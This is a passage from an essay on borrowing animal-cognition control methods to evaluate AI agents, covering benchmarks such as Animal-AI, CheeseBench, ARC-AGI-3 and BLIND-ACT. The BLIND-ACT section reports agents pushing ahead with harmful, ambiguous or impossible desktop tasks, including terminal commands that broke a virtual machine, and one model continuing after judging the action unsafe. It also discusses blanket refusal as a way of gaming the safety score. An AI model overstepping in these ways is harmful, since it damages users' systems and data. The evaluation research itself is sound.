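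The objection is much weaker if the experimenter checks separately that the model pursues the goal. Keeling and colleagues did this by offering 1, 2 or 3 points unconditionally, and every model took 3. This is the counterpart of offering a rat free food. If a model passes such a check and then fails a detour, indifference to points is probably not the reason, although the model may still not try hard enough. The prompt must also leave the choice of action open, so the experimenter can write "Maximize your points" but not "go around the wall to maximize your points."

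An instructed task is poor evidence of what a model would pursue without being told, however well the task is controlled. The potion game is better evidence, but its prompt still described a game about making potions, and a model could treat that description as a request.

An experimenter could also build deprivation and satiation into the task. The Animal-AI arena subtracts points at every step, but the loss is the same however much the agent has eaten. Suppose instead that an agent has a food store that holds 10 units and slowly runs down, and that the software scores each meal by

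value of a meal = (shortfall before eating)² − (shortfall after eating)²

where the shortfall is 10 minus the amount in the store. A meal adds 2 units. When the store is at 4, the meal is worth 36 − 16 = 20 points, but when the store is at 8 it is worth only 4. If the way to the food crosses a zone that costs 10 points, the agent should cross it in the first case and stay away in the second.

The agent would also have a water store, with a separate command to refill it. After the agent had learned what each command did, the experimenter could fill one store and offer both commands without showing more scores. If the agent chose whichever it lacked, food or water, it would be adjusting to its current needs. The experimenter could then repeat a maze at several levels of shortfall, as with the hungry fish. If the agent solved the maze only when the shortfall was large, its failures at other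 times would not show that it lacked the ability. The stores would still matter to the agent only because they affected the score, so its want for food or water would still come from the instruction to maximize the score.

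## What these tests detect that agent benchmarks miss

A completion score is the share of tasks that an agent finishes, but researchers who study animals usually record more than success. Beyret and colleagues point out that in a maze with several arms, an animal that returns to arms it has already explored seems to lack spatial memory, whether or not it eventually finds the food.

The table compares what a completion score would report in seven of the cases so far with what a control condition revealed.

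| Test | What a completion score reports | What the researchers changed | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and doors (GPT-OSS-20B) | The agent always reaches the goal | They removed the door and left a key | It still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but fetched the useless key in 17% |
| A-not-B questions (Llama3-8b, CommonsenseQA) | 92% correct | They made A the answer to every example | 62% correct |
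| Famous riddles (nine models) | 85% correct | They changed a few words to remove the trick | 51% correct |
| Scheduling tools (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | The agent calls a working tool on 94% of turns | They switched to a group of tools that had never worked before | It missed the working group on 34% of turns |
| Water maze in text | Success at a test of spatial learning | They ran a program that only looks for the goal marker | The program succeeded every time without learning anything |
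| Marshmallow test (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) | 24% of agents give in | They removed the assigned age and attitude to sweets | Almost no agent gave in |
| Investment fund (four models) | Agents keep stocks they should sell | They deleted the record of the earlier phase | A longer earlier phase no longer made a significant difference |

A completion score would have missed the problem entirely only in the first case, because the agent fetched the key and reached the goal anyway. In the next three, the completion score fell when the researchers changed the task. An ordinary benchmark could detect these weaknesses by including both versions of each task and comparing the results. Much of what animal research offers is therefore a way of pairing tasks, which doesn't require a new kind of score.

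In each of the last three cases, the control changed the explanation of the behavior. The controls made success in the water maze less impressive, but they also made Gemini look less impatient and the investment agents look less attached to profit.

Some cases are missing from the table because nobody has run the control that would explain them. It is still unclear whether the models in the Animal-AI arena failed at reasoning or at steering, or why most frontier models did badly in CheeseBench's shuttle box. No one has run a full outcome-devaluation test on a language-model agent either.

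### Five principles from animal research

*Position* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators of language models should adopt five principles from research on animals. The first is to design control conditions "with an adversarial attitude", which means trying to disprove one's own explanation. In a 1967 experiment, chimpanzees saw a picture and then had to pick the matching one from several. They were right more than 90% of the time, but further controls showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about what to choose and had no general idea of matching.

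Another principle is to vary the materials. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether monkeys can tell how many spots are in a picture. More spots usually cover a larger area, so the monkeys could compare areas instead. If the researcher keeps the total area constant, the spots get smaller as their number increases, and the monkeys could use spot size. Brannon and Terrace used seven sets of pictures to rule out such shortcuts. The grids with keys need to vary too, since the model may be responding to the word "key".

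Rane and colleagues also recommend studying how a subject fails as well as how often. Two agents that miss a working tool equally often may have different problems if one keeps calling the old tool and the other calls no tool.

They also advise keeping claims about behavior separate from claims about what produces it. Adult meerkats give injured prey to young pups and do this less as the pups grow up. Researchers call this "functional" teaching because it has the effect of teaching, whether or not the adults understand what the pups know. By the same convention, an agent that waits 20 steps for a second marshmallow shows functional delay of gratification.

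The last principle is to "meet the organism where it is" by choosing a task the subject can take part in. An experimenter who wants to study reasoning in the Animal-AI arena should first check that the model can steer.

### Transitive inference

Rane and colleagues applied these principles to transitive inference, the ability to conclude that A is greater than C when told that A is greater than B and B is greater than C. Researchers have studied it in young children, rats and wasps. The review draft of *Position* describes two experiments with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024.

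In the first experiment, the prompt listed six comparisons that linked seven items in a chain, and the model had to compare other pairs from the chain. The items were animals in order of size, animals in reverse order, or random strings of characters. The reversed order contradicted the animals' real sizes, but the logic was the same.

The second experiment left out words such as "bigger". The model saw two unrelated words, chose one, and was told whether its choice was correct. Seven words, A to G, formed six neighboring pairs, and the earlier word in each pair was always correct. After ten trials with each pair, the model had to choose between words it had never seen together, such as B and F. The model could not solve this by counting how often each word had been correct, because B was correct against C but not A, and F was correct against G but not E, so both had been correct in half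 their trials.

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Short chains, such as A against C | 100% |
| Seven animals, largest to smallest | 97% |
| Seven random strings | 92% |
| Seven animals in reverse order | 78% |
| Seven words learned by trial and error | 40% |

A benchmark of short chains would have given GPT-4o a perfect score. The draft concludes that the model has no general ability to make transitive inferences. The model did 14 points worse with reversed animals than with random strings, about which it had no prior beliefs. This is good evidence that its answers depended partly on the content.

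The 40% result, roughly chance, is harder to interpret. GPT-4o learned each pair within three to five trials, so it could follow the task. But nothing in the trials indicated that the seven items formed a single ranking, and they might not have formed one. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every option beats one option and loses to another. A model that learned six separate facts and guessed at the rest would also score at chance. An experimenter could add a sentence saying that the items have a fixed order. If accuracy rose sharply, the model could make the inference but had not recognized that the task called for it.

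In the first experiment, GPT-4o made fewer errors when comparing items that were far apart in a chain, as people, pigeons and macaques do. Under the fourth principle, this similarity in behavior does not show that the cause is the same.

### Mitchell's six principles

The six principles in Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* overlap with these five. The table gives one use for each.

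| Principle | A use in the tests described here |
|---|---|
| Be aware of your tendency to see human traits | Don't take "I wait" as a sign that the agent finds waiting hard |
| Doubt every hypothesis and control for other strategies | Run a search program on a maze before crediting a model with spatial memory |
| Test new variations | Replace "key" with an invented word |
| Be curious about mechanisms | Remove old commands from the transcript to see whether the model is copying them |
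| Distinguish ability from performance | Mark the route on the arena floor to test steering alone |
| Analyze failures and value negative results | Check which commands an agent sent on the trials it failed |

The last principle helps to explain one of CheeseBench's results. GPT-4.1 failed every trial in the radial arm maze, which tests memory, but Bugaud reports that the model mostly chose the command to stay where it was. An agent that rarely moves will fail a maze even if its memory is good.

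Mitchell also gives a reason to look beyond accuracy scores, which count all correct answers as equally good. In her group's experiment, people and models solved colored-grid puzzles and stated the rule behind each answer. When they solved a puzzle, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and models about 70%. In the remaining cases, the models gave a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended feature.

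Controls can take years to settle a question. In 2007, researchers reported that infants prefer a puppet that helps another up a hill to one that pushes it down. In 2012, a second team noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only when it was helped, and found that infants preferred whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing. The first team's lead author disputed this in 2015. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Most of the language-model results in this field come from one experiment by one team, so some of them may also fail to hold up under further controls and replication.

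### The case for ordinary benchmarks

If a company wants an agent to repair software, success on a benchmark of software repairs should predict the agent's usefulness better than success on a marshmallow test, because the benchmark's tasks resemble the work.

This argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. A benchmark can resemble useful work and still measure it badly. According to *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), researchers rarely check whether current benchmark scores match the real-world results they are supposed to represent. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) cites a finding that seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks either let a trivial agent pass or give credit for incorrect work. The same paper argues that a benchmark's ranking of agents is easier to defend than its scores.

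Another objection is that many animal-style tests are small and their results depend heavily on the interface. CheeseBench has both problems, and Bugaud notes that scoring every model on the view from above, instead of on its best view, would lower the scores by about 5 to 15 points. These problems are good reasons to distrust a ranking based on such a test, but weaker reasons to reject a comparison between two versions of a task if the interface stays the same and there are enough trials.

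The record of what an agent did on an ordinary benchmark can show some of what these tests detect, including a detour to a useless key. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that these records contain information missing from the final score, such as whether an agent ignored a requirement to ask the user for confirmation. But a record covers only the situation the agent was in. Researchers still need tests that change the situation, as Pfungst had to do to explain Clever Hans's answers.

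### ARC-AGI-3 withholds the instructions

Some mainstream benchmarks now use methods that resemble those of animal research. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of puzzle games played on a grid of colored cells. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, but doesn't explain the rules or what counts as winning. The model has to work these out from the results of its actions, much as a rat does in an unfamiliar box.

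The designers guarded against leakage by leaving words, numbers and recognizable objects such as keys out of the games, keeping the games' descriptive names private, and making only 25 of the 135 games public. They also used random play as a control and aimed for levels that a random player would solve at most once in 10,000 attempts, although some of the easy opening levels are exceptions.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. When the foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people have solved each one. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

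The score for each level depends on how many actions the agent needed compared with a typical person who finished it:

level score = (person's actions ÷ agent's actions)²

If the person needed 10 actions, an agent that needed 20 scores 25% and one that needed 100 scores 1%. A cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than the person. Later levels count for more in a game's total score.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same day. Most of the difference came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With the Standard harness, which produced the lower score, the model had to write down anything it would need later. The Provider Adapter harness also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one move to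 the next and condensed long conversations. The two scores used different reasoning settings, but at the highest setting the gap was still about 36 points (62.7% against 98.6%).

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI has an interest in showing that the harness caused the low scores, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra support that explanation. Sensitivity to the interface is therefore not unique to animal-style tests.

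ARC-AGI-3 can also detect some things that a completion score misses, since an agent that fetched a useless key would lose points for the extra moves. But the move count alone can't show whether the agent was exploring sensibly or responding to an object that no longer mattered. The benchmark also has no condition in which winning loses its value. Astra's near-perfect score is strong evidence that it can discover a goal and reach it efficiently, but a devaluation test would show whether it stops when the goal is no longer worth reaching.

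### BLIND-ACT and goals that an agent should drop

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that question with BLIND-ACT, a benchmark of 90 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. Each task contains a reason to stop, ask or check before going ahead. The researchers counted how often an agent showed an intention to take the unwanted action and how often it completed it. The table gives the averages for nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

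| Problem with the task | Example | Intended it | Finished it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful context | Post the contents of a file that turns out to contain a threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Ambiguity | Run "the script" in a folder that contains two | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible goal | Create a 20,000 GB partition on a 54 GB disk | 87.4% | 28.9% |

The small model Llama-3.2-11B showed an intention to carry out the unwanted action in 88.8% of tasks but finished it in only 17.7%, usually because it wasn't good enough at using the computer. A completion score would therefore make it look misleadingly safe.

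When agents couldn't create the enormous partition through the normal menus, some tried terminal commands, which sometimes left the virtual machine unable to start. These agents kept pursuing the goal but switched methods when one failed, so their behavior was not perseveration.

The agents' goal may also have differed from the one the researchers had in mind. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the partition was unsafe and unrealistic, then continued because the user had asked for it. An agent whose goal is a working partition should stop at that point, but one whose goal is to carry out instructions still has a reason to try.

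BLIND-ACT lacks the matched control that an animal researcher would add. An agent that refused every request would get an almost perfect score, so a good score could reflect either good judgment or general reluctance. For example, telling Claude Opus 4 to reflect before each step reduced its rate of unwanted intentions from 63.3% to 21.1%. To find out why, the researchers could pair each task with an acceptable one, such as creating a 2 GB partition on a disk with enough space. If the agent had become more discerning, it would still complete the acceptable tasks.

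The researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced the behavior, so the 80.8% average is also not an estimate of how often agents behave this way in ordinary use.

### Do these scores predict failures in real use?

None of the animal-style experiments described here compared an agent's score with its later failures in deployment, and no other study seems to have done so. It is a reasonable guess that an agent that keeps calling a broken tool in a test will also do so in deployment.

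Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose a way to check such claims. They recommend evaluating agents by predictive validity, the correlation between agents' rankings on the tasks in an evaluation and their rankings on tasks outside it. They present a plan for a pilot study.

The same idea would work for the test with scheduling tools. Researchers would rank several agents by how often they kept calling a group of tools that had stopped working. They would then put the same agents to work and rank them by how often they repeatedly called a broken service. A standard measure of agreement between two rankings is

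rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of agents. Suppose there are five agents and the second ranking swaps first with second and third with fourth. Four agents have each moved one place, so the sum is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. That sounds high, but about 7% of random orderings of five agents would agree at least as well, so a convincing study would need many more agents.

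The researchers would also need to rank the agents by an ordinary completion score. The animal-style test would be useful to a company choosing an agent only if it helped predict which of several agents with similar completion scores would fail.

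## Where the comparison between animals and models fails

Rats and language models are very different subjects, even when an experiment has careful wording and a clear goal. A rat is one of many individuals, with its own history of experience and a body that must act while the world keeps moving. A language model differs in each of these respects, and each difference undermines some comparisons but not others.

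### What counts as one subject

When Mecattaf and colleagues plotted their Animal-AI results, they drew error bars covering the middle half of scores for the children and for the trained agents, but drew none for the language models. They explain that the children were different individuals, whereas each model's attempts all came from the same individual.

Repeated tests of one subject reveal more and more about that subject but little about others of its kind. If n subjects make m attempts each, the uncertainty in the group's average is given by

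(standard error)² = variance between subjects ÷ n + variance between one subject's attempts ÷ (n × m)

Suppose children pass half of a set of tasks on average, and their individual pass rates typically differ from that average by 15 percentage points. An estimate of the average from 50 children with four attempts each would typically be wrong by about four points, compared with about 15 for an estimate from 200 attempts by one child. That child may be unusually good or bad at the tasks, and further attempts by the same child would hardly reduce the error.

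The error bars in CheeseBench show only how much a score might change with more trials of the same kind. Bugaud ran each model once under each condition, so the bars don't show how much the score would change with a reworded prompt or a similar model.

It is also unclear what larger group a model represents. Laboratory mice of one inbred strain are almost identical genetically, but each mouse grows up and learns separately. Ten runs of Claude share everything the model learned in training. The closest equivalent to ten mice would be ten models, each trained separately from different random starting values. That is feasible for small models but very expensive for large ones.

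Experiments that need only one subject avoid this problem. Visalberghi and Limongelli needed to test only the capuchin Rb to show that Rb relied on distance, and an experimenter can compare one model's behavior with and without a useless key. A model's score can also be ranked among those of 59 children, since this treats the model as one more player. But a general claim that language models do worse than children requires samples of both.

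### Learning history

Experimenters can control what an animal has experienced. In 2011, Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara studied how inexperienced chicks reason about hidden objects. If a chick has never seen one object hide another and still searches in a sensible place, it can't have learned to do so by watching things disappear. Experimenters can't run this test on a trained language model, because its training text contains many descriptions of people hiding and finding things. A model's success at finding hidden objects is not evidence that the ability can develop without experience.

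Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, points out that tests for people rely on assumptions that may not hold for models, such as that the test-taker hasn't memorized huge amounts of text related to the questions. On one coding benchmark, GPT-4 did much better on problems published before 2021, when its training text ended, than on later ones. Using only problems newer than the model partly substitutes for controlling its experience. This works less well for animal tests, because a new maze still follows a design that people have been writing about for decades.

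CheeseBench compares trained rodents with models that are new to the tasks. Bugaud based the rodent scores on animals with 4 to 30 training sessions, whereas each model had a single run. But the models had learned from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Nobody knows whether that gives them a larger advantage than the rodents get from practice, so a gap of a few points would be hard to interpret even if the rodent scores were exact.

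Preparation just before a test is easier to match, and matching it can change the result. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a dispute about sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty." Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled the hardest sentences of this type better than language models. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models received none. When he added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

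A worked example did not have this effect in the Animal-AI arena. Mecattaf and colleagues suggest a closer comparison, in which a model would play all 40 tasks in one long conversation and could learn from earlier tasks, as the children could. They did not try this because of the cost.

Researchers can also change a subject's history to learn what it contributes. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes image-recognition networks that labeled a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant, whereas people call it a cat. When Geirhos and colleagues trained such networks on pictures in which texture did not identify the object, the networks began to rely on shape. The original difference between the networks and people therefore came largely from the training pictures. Experiments like this are informative because the researchers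 know exactly how the two training histories differ.

### Body and time

An animal perceives its surroundings as it moves, so it can correct a movement halfway through. The children in the Animal-AI arena could do this too, but the language models could not. The models also had to allow for the agent's momentum in advance, because a command to go forward 35 units took the agent all the way across an arena 40 units wide.

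The arena and the text mazes also do not change while a model reasons. A rat that hesitates in the shuttle box gets a shock after ten seconds, but a model can write several pages before deciding to stay where it is. Comparisons of speed or hesitation therefore mean little, because a model's response time depends on its hardware and how much it writes.

The amount of computation a model uses is a closer equivalent to an animal's time, and it can determine whether the model succeeds. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. In one example, the model had to identify what was too big in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then had to get larger jars. It favored "jars" after little processing but correctly favored "glow sticks" after more.

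An experimenter could make reasoning take time by moving the arena forward one step for every 100 words the model writes. A model that wrote too much would miss a rolling ball. Even without this change, researchers can still compare which routes animals and models choose and how many moves they waste.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish performance, what a subject does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability. Firestone argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction. Infants, for example, drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. In experiments, infants looked longer at objects floating in midair than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised.

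Researchers can also test language models in ways that avoid difficulties unrelated to the ability being tested. Hu and Frank, whose work Millière and Rathkopf discuss, asked models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was better English, and also measured which sentence the models assigned a higher probability. The second method often gave better results, because a model can be sensitive to grammar without answering questions about it well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about false-belief tests, where a model that can't answer in the required format may still assign the correct ending a higher probability.

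A similar approach could help explain the Animal-AI results. Mecattaf and colleagues cite a 2024 test by Jassim and colleagues, who showed models videos of simulated scenes and asked whether the scenes were physically plausible. In some, objects vanished when they went behind something else. The models did no better than chance, even though the test required no steering. This is some evidence that clumsy controls weren't the only problem in the arena, but a model could fail the video test because it perceives video poorly.

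Firestone recommends three ways to make a comparison "species-fair": give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or give each a version of the task that suits it. He and a colleague tried the second with images that look like meaningless patterns to people but that a network had confidently labeled as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When people had to choose from labels available to the network, they picked the network's label more often than chance would predict.

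The same approach would suit the Animal-AI arena, where children could play by writing scripts, as the models had to. If the children's scores fell to the models' level, the need to write scripts would explain most of the gap. If they still did much better, the case that the models lacked physical common sense would be stronger.

Fair tests can also confirm that a difference is real. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine scored at or near chance. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network failed after a million examples. Neither the networks' vision nor the choice of answers could explain this, and ducklings and pigeons can do similar tasks. The networks are much older than today's language models and work differently, so the result doesn't apply to those models, though the same method can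 be used to test them.

Firestone's other example is weaker because it relies on a single chimpanzee, Nim. Researchers taught him sign language, since chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, but he never learned its grammar. Firestone takes this as a reason to think that chimpanzees lack the ability. Nim's failure may be specific to him, though his success would have been enough to show that a chimpanzee can learn grammar.

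### Right answers from unintended rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure competence separately from performance in the colored-grid experiment from Mitchell's group. They gave three models 480 puzzles, once as grids of numbers and once as images. The models stated a rule with each answer, and the researchers judged whether it was the intended rule, an unintended rule that still fit the examples, or wrong.

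In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each color, and removing the first two. This rule fit the examples but gave the wrong answer to the puzzle.

| Model | Text: correct grids | Text: correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule | Images: correct grids | Images: intended rule stated |
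|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

The third column gives shares of the correct grids, while the others give shares of all the puzzles. Accuracy overstated the models' ability to find the intended rule with text and understated it with images, because with images they often stated the right rule but then produced the wrong grid.

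People solved 73% of the puzzles, and about 7% of their correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The comparison between people and o3 is less secure than the one between text and images, partly because Beger and colleagues couldn't classify the rules for another 19% of people's correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be smaller than the 7% figure suggests. People also saw only images, and the researchers acknowledge that people might use some of the same shortcuts if they saw numbers. Nobody recorded the rules behind people's wrong answers, so it is unknown how often they understood a puzzle but made a slip.

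A model may also not have used its stated rule to solve the puzzle. The grids matched the stated rules in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, but this doesn't show that the models used those rules to produce the grids. When each model repeated 48 puzzles three times, its rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. The overall percentage of rules in each category was stable, so these percentages describe a model's general tendencies better than its approach to any one puzzle.

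### One error with several causes

Two subjects can make the same mistake for unrelated reasons. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz describe a test in which an experimenter puts food in a container, moves the container out of sight, leaves the food in a new place and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the food, as if they didn't know it still existed. Later research found that they were following the container, and other tests suggest that dogs do understand that hidden objects still exist.

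A child who gets a long addition wrong may have forgotten to carry a digit, but a language model may fail because of how its software divides numbers into tokens. If the software groups digits in threes from the left, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 234567 becomes 234 and 567, so digits with the same place value don't line up. Grouping from the right splits the first number into 1, 234 and 567, which lines up with the second. Voudouris and his coauthors report that grouping from the right can greatly improve a model's arithmetic, which would be surprising if the model were forgetting to carry as a child does.

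Human ages and animal species are therefore poor measures of a model's ability. Han and colleagues compared the models in their A-not-B experiment to infants, but infants who reach for A and models that answer "A" may have little else in common. Many abilities develop together in children, so a child who reasons like a typical four-year-old probably also talks and remembers like one. A model's abilities don't follow this pattern. In CheeseBench, Claude Opus 4.7 beat the rodent reference in the radial maze but fell short of it in the shuttle box.

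Researchers can still compare what makes an error more or less likely. Infants make the A-not-B error more often after a longer delay. If a model's errors depended on the number of earlier A answers but not on any delay, that would be evidence of a different cause.

### Judging models by human standards

Most warnings about these comparisons concern anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human traits where there are none. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers also make the opposite mistake, which they call anthropocentric bias. Researchers show this bias when they treat every failure as proof that a model lacks the ability being tested, without considering other obstacles, or when they deny that a model has an ability because it works differently from a person. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model can add if it has learned a general method of addition, even one that no human uses,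 but not if it has only memorized a table of answers.

An obvious reply is that humans are the only clear example of thinking with language, so there is no other standard to use. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to begin with human abilities. But they think researchers should use a human ability to guide their search for something similar in models, without requiring models to match it in every detail.

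Their first point could become an excuse for any failure. For example, models did well at analogies between strings of letters but did worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version required counting, which the models did badly. Defenders of a model can always suggest another obstacle, which is also why Macphail's claim about animal intelligence was so hard to disprove. The suggestion is useful only if someone tests it, such as by giving the model a tool for counting. If the model's score recovers, counting was the problem, and if not, the case against the model is stronger.

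The human standard is often too high. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls judging other minds against an exaggerated view of human ability "anthropofabulation." For example, children did worse on the Animal-AI tests than the designers had expected people to do. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions a related double standard, in which researchers dismiss people's grammatical errors as slips but count a model's errors as evidence that it lacks the ability.

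Psychological terms can introduce either bias. *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care* (Shevlin and Halina, 2019) calls for careful and consistent language when comparing artificial and biological intelligence. "Perseveration" is a safer term than "temptation" because it describes a pattern of behavior, so it can apply to a rat or a model without implying that the cause is the same. "Temptation" implies that the subject feels drawn to something, which researchers cannot establish by counting eaten marshmallows.

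### Can comparative psychology handle these differences?

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz reply that comparative psychologists have always studied subjects with different bodies and senses. Researchers have used cognitive terms to describe bees and octopuses, and more recently plants and slime molds, which have no nervous system. The field has had to learn to avoid both overestimating animals' abilities, as people did with Clever Hans, and underestimating them, as researchers did in the early tests of dogs.

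This is a good reply to the objection about bodies and senses. An experimenter who can design a fair test for both a dog and an octopus should be able to allow for a model's lack of hands. The reply is less convincing about learning history, because a model may have read descriptions of the experiments before taking part in them, which no animal has done. The field also has little experience with subjects that can start every trial from an identical state, though that ability is partly an advantage. An experimenter can repeat a model's first trial a thousand times, which is impossible with a rat, and change one word of the prompt each time.
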